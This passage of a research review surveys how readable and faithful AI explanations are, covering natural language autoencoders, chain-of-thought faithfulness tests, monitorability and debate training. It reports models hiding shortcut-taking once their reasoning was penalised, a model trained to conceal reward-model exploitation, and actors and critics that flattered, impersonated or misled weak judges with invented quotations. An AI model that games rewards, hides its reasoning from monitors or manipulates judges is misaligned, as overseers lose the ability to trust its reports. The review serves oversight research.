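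Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether complete traces were right. In one version of the test, a larger model had planted an error in the middle of a trace and carried it through to the conclusion. On mathematics problems, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90, or 0.84 after accounting for length. On the LSAT, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with catching more errors. On the science questions, no benefit remained after accounting for length. The results probably differ by subject because a reader can redo a sum from a trace but cannot work out a missing fact about chemistry.

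The checkers' performance also depended on the type of error. Roytburg and colleagues scored them by F1, which falls with missed errors and false alarms. On traces from GPT-OSS-120B, F1 was 0.83 for planted errors but only 0.47 for the model's own errors on hard problems. On R1's traces, it was 0.90 and 0.85, respectively. If critics behave similarly, a weak judge that does well on planted errors may still miss the mistakes a strong critic makes on its own.

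Roytburg and colleagues tested no people and acknowledge that legibility for people could differ. The CoTemp QA ratings suggest that it does. R1's traces ranked third of 12 when the reader was a weak model and last of four when the readers were people. The two rankings included different competitors, and people compared R1's traces with much shorter texts. But extra length probably helps when the reader is a model and hurts when the reader is a person, because people get tired and lose patience. A weak model resembles a person who lacks expertise, but it is a poor guide to how much that person will read.

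In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found closer agreement between models and people. They took one model's reasoning, had another model remove any statement of the answer, and measured how often five models given that reasoning reached the same answer. On questions that ask for a clinical value, such as a risk score, from a patient's notes, sharing the reasoning raised agreement among the five models from 25% to as much as 66%, though they often agreed on a wrong answer.

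Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated reasoning from four sources. Two were single models, and two were combinations in which two models proposed each sentence and a third selected the one it scored as least surprising. The sources that produced more agreement among models also got higher clarity ratings. This suggests that what helps models doesn't generally conflict with what people can follow, but the evidence is weak because there were only four sources. All four raised the models' accuracy to nearly the same level, between 38% and 40%, so the study could hardly have shown whether the most helpful reasoning was the clearest. Many of the raters lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations, so Pal and colleagues asked only for their impressions.

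Models can also agree more without becoming more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning on the clinical questions and gave their reasoning to the same five readers. For one model, the readers' agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.39 while their accuracy stayed at about 0.30. For the other, agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.44. If people find reasoning clearer when models agree more after reading it, training could make reasoning seem clearer without making it more reliable.

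## What happens when an explanation is scored by a model that decodes it?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are the clearest case of text optimised for a machine reader. One model describes in words the numbers that make up another model's internal state, and the description scores well if a third model can reconstruct those numbers from it.

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from one layer of calculation to the next. Activations hold what the model has computed so far, but people cannot read them directly.

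### From numbers to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two modified copies of the target model, the model they want to study.

- The verbalizer receives one activation, h, in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
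- The reconstructor reads only z and outputs AR(z), its estimate of h.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing that average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6.

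The two models train together. The reconstructor learns to estimate the real activations more accurately. The verbalizer writes several explanations of one activation, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The wording matters only through its effect on the reconstructor, just as a critique's wording matters only through its effect on the judge when the judge's verdict determines the critic's reward.

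Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising. To address this, they gave both models a warm start on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text that broke off partway and summarised what a model would be using to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. Reinforcement learning therefore began with a verbalizer that wrote ordinary prose, and a KL penalty, the same kind of drift penalty used in training critics, kept its writing close to that.

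### What Anthropic found

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations also became more informative. In five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, scores rose during training for NLAs of three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6.

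In one case study, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and Opus then used "rabbit" as the rhyme. But the explanation also quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

To check for hidden content in the explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote them and measured FVE again. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. FVE fell much further when they compressed the explanations to two or three sentences or removed contradictions. Both changes delete content, so a fall was expected, but the second result still suggests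 that contradictory claims were helping the reconstructor.

Writing quality declined steadily during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly level. In the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore recommends reading the explanations for themes and looking for independent evidence before trusting them.

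Even so, NLAs helped with auditing. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditors with NLAs discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. These auditors were language models, so the result is weak evidence about human readers.

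People did benefit from the explanations in another case. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and the explanations mentioned that language well before the reply. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but not the answers, and they then found such examples.

### Starting from false descriptions

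In a 2026 experiment, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much an NLA depends on its warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the descriptions in the warm start. Claude wrote normal summaries for one NLA and false statements related to the text for another. For example, when the text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also discusses the experiment.

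| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the whole NLA after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, whether or not it would convince anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims in explanations of 1,000 new snippets. At the end of training, 99.3% of the false-start NLA's claims were implausible, yet its FVE was only 0.02 lower than the normal NLA's. Reinforcement learning also reduced the normal NLA's share of plausible claims by almost two thirds.

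Two milder experiments show what kind of text the training does remove. In one, Claude ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to copy it, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. In the other, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout the summary, and by step 200 only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims could survive if they helped, or if they took up too little space to be worth replacing.

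Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why such false text can score so well. One is that a few true details account for most of the score. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly. The activation comes from that final position, and earlier work had found that deleting the paragraph about the final token ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs has little effect. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

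The false claims may also follow a pattern. If Claude makes different false claims about cooking than about sport, the reconstructor can learn which subject each kind of claim indicates. The two reasons are compatible, but the final-paragraph run directly supports only the first. In one example, a text about gym exercises broke off at "exer". The normal NLA described marketing for elderly people's rehabilitation, and the false-start NLA described a book about exercise. Both were wrong about the details but close to the subject, and both quoted "exer".

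### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstructing an activation from an NLA's text tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a text can pass this test even if it describes the activation wrongly.

Denamganaï turns the objection into a proof. Take any NLA and any reversible rule σ that exchanges one text for another, such as swapping "dog" and "recipe" wherever they occur. The verbalizer, AV, applies the rule after writing, and the reconstructor, AR, reverses it before reading:

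(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The symbol ∘ means that the step on the right happens first. The two changes cancel, so every reconstruction and every score stays the same. But a person would now read about recipes when the target model was processing a text about dogs. The reconstructor can still use the information, but someone who reads the words in their normal sense cannot. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a person learns anything true. The proof shows that the score allows such an NLA, but not how often training produces one.

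Denamganaï also tested Anthropic's released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. A judge model read an explanation and tried to pick out a true account of the conversation from alternatives that differed in one or two claims. The score was the average share of alternatives that the true account beat, with ties counting as half. The judge could rule out some alternatives without the right explanation, so Denamganaï used its score with an explanation of a different conversation as a baseline. For Qwen, the right explanation raised the score from 0.563 to 0.615, which is 12% of the distance to a perfect 1. For Gemma, the figure was 26%. When the judge read the Qwen conversations themselves instead of explanations, the figure was 99.7%.

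The same judge did much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's explanations. These explanations usually contain enough detail to identify the conversation they belong to, but rarely enough to determine what was said in it.

Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, yet it separated true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did, so a private code does not explain this weakness. Gemma's explanations did show some signs of a convention shared with Gemma's own reconstructor, which had an advantage in one version of the test.

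However, codes can develop. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of that reliance disappeared, but the true claims still helped.

Dingeto found a different problem in the released Qwen NLA. Reversing a specific claim noticeably changed the reconstruction in only about 2% of 1,517 cases, though the true share is probably higher because the test misses many real effects. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends mainly on the gist. Anthropic's paraphrase results are compatible with this, because a careful paraphrase preserves the gist and repeats any false details. So someone still has to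 check the claims against the text.

### Are larger models more truthful?

Zhang and Turner studied one small, fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents Anthropic had used for it. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, especially about themes. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than either of Zhang and Turner's, so better reconstruction does not explain its accuracy, though FVE is only roughly comparable between different target models.

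*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model read each explanation without the original text, answered questions about the text's topic, tone and grammar, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates. A judge that could see the text then checked each claim in the explanation. All figures are percentages.

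| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

The two largest models have the lowest rates of unsupported claims, but about three quarters of their claims are still unsupported. Even so, the explanations are very useful to a model that decodes them. The last column overstates how many claims are false, because a claim can be correct about the activation without being supported by the text so far. For example, the text didn't support the claim about the rabbit in the couplet because Opus had not yet written the word.

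Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed level, while Zhang and Turner had found that it rose in their normal run. The studies used different models and graders, but better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful in any of the normal runs.

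The explanations came to contain more than a theme. Lek and colleagues compared texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who had lent the book. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer two or three times as much probability with the explanation of the right sentence as with the explanation of the other. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11.

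They also found that a different reward reduces the problem. With squared error, an explanation is rewarded only if it shifts the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right average to zero, so the best possible guess has the same expected error as before. In Flow-NLA, their alternative, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, and the explanation is rewarded for helping to remove the noise, which makes "horizontal" useful. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen and from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma, with similar utility overall. Most claims still failed the check, which is unsurprising because the new reward does not compare them with the text either.

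### Checking a claim by steering

Steering gives evidence about particular claims without relying on FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation of the couplet, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation. At a high enough steering strength, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

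In another test, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Opus choose odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence that the explanation reflected something Opus was using, because the word added to the explanation was not one that then appeared in the answer.

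Each steering test covers only the claims that the researchers edit. The rabbit edit succeeded, but that does not make the quotation about a white jacket in the same explanation any more reliable. Steering also cannot reveal what an explanation leaves out. Denamganaï gave models hints that changed their answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear classifier could partly detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but none of the explanations at that point mentioned the hint.

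### What carries over to critiques

A reward based on verdicts or revisions has the same gap as a reconstruction loss. The false-start result suggests that such a reward may do little to correct a critic that starts with bad habits, so it matters which critiques the critic first learns to imitate. The critic's verdict also corresponds to the final token, and it can earn the whole reward even if the critic invented the faults it lists.

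False statements should be less likely to persist when the model that reads an explanation does not train with the model that writes it. A reconstructor can learn to compensate for a verbalizer's false statements, and so can a judge that trains with its critic. A fixed actor, like the one in CTRL, is more likely to act on a false statement and get the answer wrong, in which case the critic loses its reward.

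Conveying a verdict also takes much less information than reconstructing an activation. A verdict is only one bit, whereas an activation has thousands of numbers, so an explanation has to carry a good deal of information to score well.

Critics do have better access to the facts than verbalizers. A verbalizer is given a single activation, which may lack many details of the text. Dingeto found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts from Qwen's activations only about a third as accurately as the gist, so some false details in a verbalizer's explanations may be guesses that fill gaps. A critic is normally given the whole piece of work, and anyone checking the critique can read it too, as the experts did for DeepSeek's meta-verifier. Most claims about what a model is thinking can't be checked against a record like this.

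## Does a readable explanation show how the model decided?

A critique is usually about someone else's work, so its truth doesn't depend on how the critic reached its verdict. But if a model writes that it rejected the $34 answer to the shirt problem because of the tax, that is a claim about how the model decided, and redoing the sum can't show whether it is true. Such an explanation is worth reading only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the model's reasoning accurately.

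Faithfulness also matters for critiques that readers have to take on trust. If a critic reports no errors in a long proof, the reader has no specific claim to check, so the report is only as reliable as the critic's examination of the proof. A critic might also say that an essay's evidence is thin when it actually marks down all short essays. The criticism may be correct for this essay, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict how the critic will judge the next one.

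### Three kinds of test

Most of this research builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. To test for faithfulness, researchers change something that should affect the answer and see how the explanation and the answer change. Recent tests mostly use chains of thought.

In the best-known test, researchers have a model answer a question, then answer it again with an added hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is $36". If the answer changes to $36, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the expert. The standard example is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about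 39%. They also describe a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 by inventing some of the arithmetic.

Another test removes a step from the model's working or introduces an error into it. Researchers might change "The discount is $10" to "The discount is $8" and let the model continue. If the answer changes from $33 to $35.20, the model was using that line. If it stays at $33, the model may not have used the line, or it may have corrected the error without saying so. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in a sum without mentioning the change.

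Passing this test doesn't prove that a text means what it appears to mean. If a judge had learned the code "velm oq oq 7 tarn", altering the string would change its verdict, so the string would pass.

Causal mediation analysis combines the two approaches by asking how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. In its usual form, researchers take the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint, R₁, and place it after the question without the hint. They then compare the result with the model's ordinary reasoning, R₀:

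effect through the reasoning = P(hinted answer | no hint, R₁) − P(hinted answer | no hint, R₀)

Suppose a model answers $36 in 10% of attempts without the hint and 70% with it. If the reasoning R₁ still leads to $36 in 55% of attempts when the hint is removed, then 45 points of the hint's 60-point effect pass through the reasoning. The other 15 come from the hint by some route outside the text.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

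Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model in a way that people can trust. For a chain to be faithful, they say, its steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and the chain must include everything relevant that caused the conclusion. A chain that omits a decisive hint fails the last requirement. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, 17 out of 27 did. They still want people to use chains of thought for communication, but to back them up with causal tests.

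Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the planted-hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. They support this with three results:

- Other measures of faithfulness passed many of the chains that the hint test had failed, more than 50% of them in some models.
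- Models mentioned the hint far more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning, up to 90% of the time in some settings.
- Even when a chain did not mention the hint, the hint could change the answer through the chain.

The last result is the most informative. Suppose the hint is $36 and the model writes, "A quarter of $40 is $8, so the price is $32, plus $4 tax." The answer depends on the wrong discount, so the chain accurately shows how the model got from the question to $36, but not why it wrote $8. That is enough for someone checking the answer, who can find the mistake. But a reader who wants to know whether the model defers to whatever an expert supposedly thinks learns nothing from the chain, and may attribute the answer to carelessness.

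The other two results are weaker support. Measures of faithfulness test different things, so passing one doesn't make up for failing another. The 90% figure also depends on how the budget is used. If it allows several attempts at a question and one mention is enough, a model that mentions the hint in only 25% of attempts has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in eight. A person who reads a single chain would still have only a 25% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

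The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint is not enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can omit much of the internal computation and still be informative. They still disagree about which omissions matter. A hint that changes the answer by itself is hard to dismiss as a detail, so Zaman and Srivastava's reply is a better argument against using the word "unfaithful" than for relying on what a model has written.

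### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

A chain of thought could contain every important step and still mislead a reader who can't tell which steps those are. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people, all native English speakers with a degree. They took R1's and Qwen3-32B's reasoning on grade-school math problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced the later one. Each participant answered 50 questions by picking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a target sentence.

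Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One question shows why the test was so hard. The problem states that James runs 60 metres in each sprint, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model moves on to something else. A more obvious choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the distance, but removing it changes nothing, perhaps because the distance is still in the problem.

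The participants were probably looking for the source of the information, while the test measured what prompted the model to write that sentence at that point. The result is good evidence that people can't predict how a model's text unfolds, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model gave its answer, because Levy and colleagues measured effects on the next sentence, not on the answer. The problems were also easy for the models. Participants scored 37.8% on R1's reasoning and 20.9%, which is below chance, on Qwen3's.

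Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured effects on the final answer instead. For each step in a chain of thought, they had the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The step's importance is its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after the step is added. If 30 of 50 continuations reach $33 before the line about tax and 45 of 50 do after it, the line has an advantage of 0.3. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction.

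Two steps from one solution to a geometry problem show that reading an explanation is not enough to tell which steps affected the answer. One mentions a possible "error in the problem setup" and a plan to check again, and the other mentions a possible error in the coordinates of point A. They look equally important, but the general remark had no effect, while the one about point A led the model to a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

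Du and colleagues asked language models to read the chains and pick out the consequential steps. They compared the models' success with guessing from how common such steps are, and with the best score possible given the random error in 50 samples. Capable models beat the guess but fell well short of the best possible score. A model trained specifically for the task came close to that score on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but found only a small part of what could be found in chains that ended in a right answer.

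This difference is encouraging for critics, whose main task is to find what went wrong. A reader can see an error in the text, such as a wrong sign or a false sum, whereas the importance of a correct step depends on what the model would otherwise have written. But part of the success may have a simpler cause, because the steps most often found to be consequential in wrong responses were those that stated the final answer, and a reader can spot those without understanding the error.

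Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models with a longer reasoning mode, did better mainly because more of their responses were likely to succeed from the first step. The reasoning mode raised that share from 24% to 61%. Their conclusion that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins goes too far, because the 50 continuations include all the reasoning that the model goes on to write. If a model always got the shirt sum right by working through it, its probability of success would start near 1 and none of its steps would have any advantage, but it might fail if it had to answer at once. A low advantage therefore means that a particular step made no difference, not that the model could have done without reasoning. On the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, almost every response had at least one consequential step.

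### Legibility and coverage

Faithfulness is hard to establish, so Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure something more modest, which is whether a person could follow the reasoning and reach the same answer from it. They use one 0 to 4 scale for legibility and another for coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. A chain of thought that is all filler gets 0 for coverage, and a complete proof gets 4. The two scores are independent. For example, a full proof in a language the user can't read has perfect coverage but no legibility, while the bare answer "33" is legible but has no coverage.

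The researchers apply the legibility and coverage scales only to hard problems that the model got right. On an easy problem, a model may write its reasoning as an afterthought. On a hard one, it probably needs the written steps, so a complete set of steps in plain language gives a person watching for misbehaviour some evidence to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro does the grading. In tests, its legibility scores fell to half or less when the researchers encoded the text or filled it with nonsense, and its coverage scores fell when they removed important steps.

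The five models that Emmons and colleagues examined scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. These scores look high compared with other evidence. R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, but people in the CoTemp QA study found its traces exhausting to follow. GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.7% for coverage, yet its partial traces were among the least useful to weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace can be coherent from one line to the next and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, so it may fill those gaps without detecting them. The studies also used different problems, which could explain some of the contrast.

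Emmons and colleagues state that their measure is distinct from faithfulness. A model could recall an answer, write a flawless proof of it afterwards and get full marks on both scales. They also warn that their scores describe how models behave by default and do not replace tests against a model that is trying to hide something. One rule could reward concealment, because a chain of thought gets full coverage if it states that the answer to a multiple-choice question was a random guess. A model could reason badly and then claim to have guessed.

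Coverage is arguably the more useful of the two scales for critiques. If a critique includes every step from the work to the verdict, a reader can check the verdict regardless of how the critic reached it.

### Penalising what a model writes

Developers who can measure how a chain of thought reads may be tempted to train the model to score well on that measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published in October 2026, describes a Google training run that trained on the chain of thought by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training reinforces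 whichever works.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

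Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who read the reasoning closely could still see most of the shortcuts, but the model used far fewer of the words that a simple search would look for.

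This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a similar Google run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the decline was probably caused by the pressure on the text rather than by ordinary training. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A reward for how a critique sounds carries a similar risk. Suppose developers penalise critics for admissions such as "I could not verify step 4", because people find them unhelpful. A critic can avoid the penalty by verifying the step, but leaving out the sentence is much easier. The critique would then read better but hide that step 4 was unverified, which is what the reader most needed to know. This differs from inventing errors, where a critic adds false claims that carry no penalty, because here it omits a true statement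 to avoid one.

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody trains on it directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do reason in writing. Better initial training and some design changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. A model that needs its written reasoning less, or can shape it more freely, is harder to monitor by reading. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. The trend is not uniform. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody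 noticed when it came out because the benchmark for this did not yet exist.

Training on the reasoning can also make it more informative, depending on what the reward measures. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for chains of thought that carry more information about the model's output. It does not penalise particular words or use a monitor that the model could learn to evade. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training, which had compressed the reasoning in one case and penalised what a monitor caught in another. Monitors that read the reasoning did better on all three models after training with the new reward. The reward does not require plain language, though, so a private code could in principle earn it too.

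## Do critiques make judges more accurate, or only persuade them?

A critique that sets out every step lets its reader check the verdict, but the reader may also accept it without checking. If a judge changes its verdict after reading a critique, the change alone doesn't show whether the judge verified the objection or simply gave in. Researchers can tell the difference by using problems with known answers and seeing how the judge responds when the critic is wrong.

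### Training against a critic

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise models that are more capable than the judge. Two models argue opposite sides of a question and the judge picks a winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment that trained models on a version of this game:

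1. An actor solves a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge model reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The actor's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If the actor wins six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

A single model learned to be both the actor and the critic, while the judge stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The actor started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers also trained one actor without a critic and another whose reward came from an answer key.

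| Source of the actor's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small, and the statistical comparison overstates its certainty by treating several answers to the same problem as independent. What happened after the peak matters more, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks without an answer key and could easily train past that point.

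Without a critic, the actor learned to tailor its solutions to the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was adding comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic called Bob to about 90% of its solutions. On one counting problem, it answered 128 and added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". The correct answer is 704, but the judge repeated the actor's argument and approved the solution.

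Some of the trained critic's objections helped the judge catch real errors. In one algebra problem, the actor based its answer on a sum's apparent minimum of about 3.62. The critic pointed out that no positive numbers produce that value, and the judge worked through the equation, agreed and rejected the answer. In another case, the critic said a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge redid the algebra and dismissed the objection.

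But much of what the critic wrote was noise. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that it used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It often conceded early in training but rarely later, because conceding helped the actor win votes, though its instructions in most runs were to confirm correct solutions.

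The researchers had to cap critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a cap, the critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured them for their length, and the critic won almost every round. The actor's accuracy then collapsed. The cap prevents this but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The critic became less honest with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the actor had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the actor reply brought the actor's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. In another run with the weakened judge, they instructed the critic to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge made more mistakes, yet the actor's accuracy improved about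 as much as with an ordinary critic.

Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain these results, but training can work with an unreliable judge as long as right solutions earn more than wrong ones on average. Suppose a judge, after reading the critiques, accepts 60% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If three quarters of the solutions are right, more than a third of its verdicts are mistaken, but the actor still doubles its expected reward by solving a problem correctly. Someone who reads a single critique can't average out the errors this way. The researchers discard the critic after training, so they mostly care about what the actor has learned.

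They also trained a critic separately, using the answer key, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were too hard to change or too noisy. A critic can therefore detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

Another recent experiment was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, when Wells and colleagues used a similar set-up with easier mathematics problems, the actor's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The two experiments used different models and limits, so they do not show how often debate training will keep a judge reliable.

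### Judges that check and judges that summarise

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that had received no further training. In each of five pairings, a strong model (the actor) solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether its solutions were right. The judge read either the actor's defence of its solution or an exchange that also included a critic, which was free to agree or disagree with the actor.

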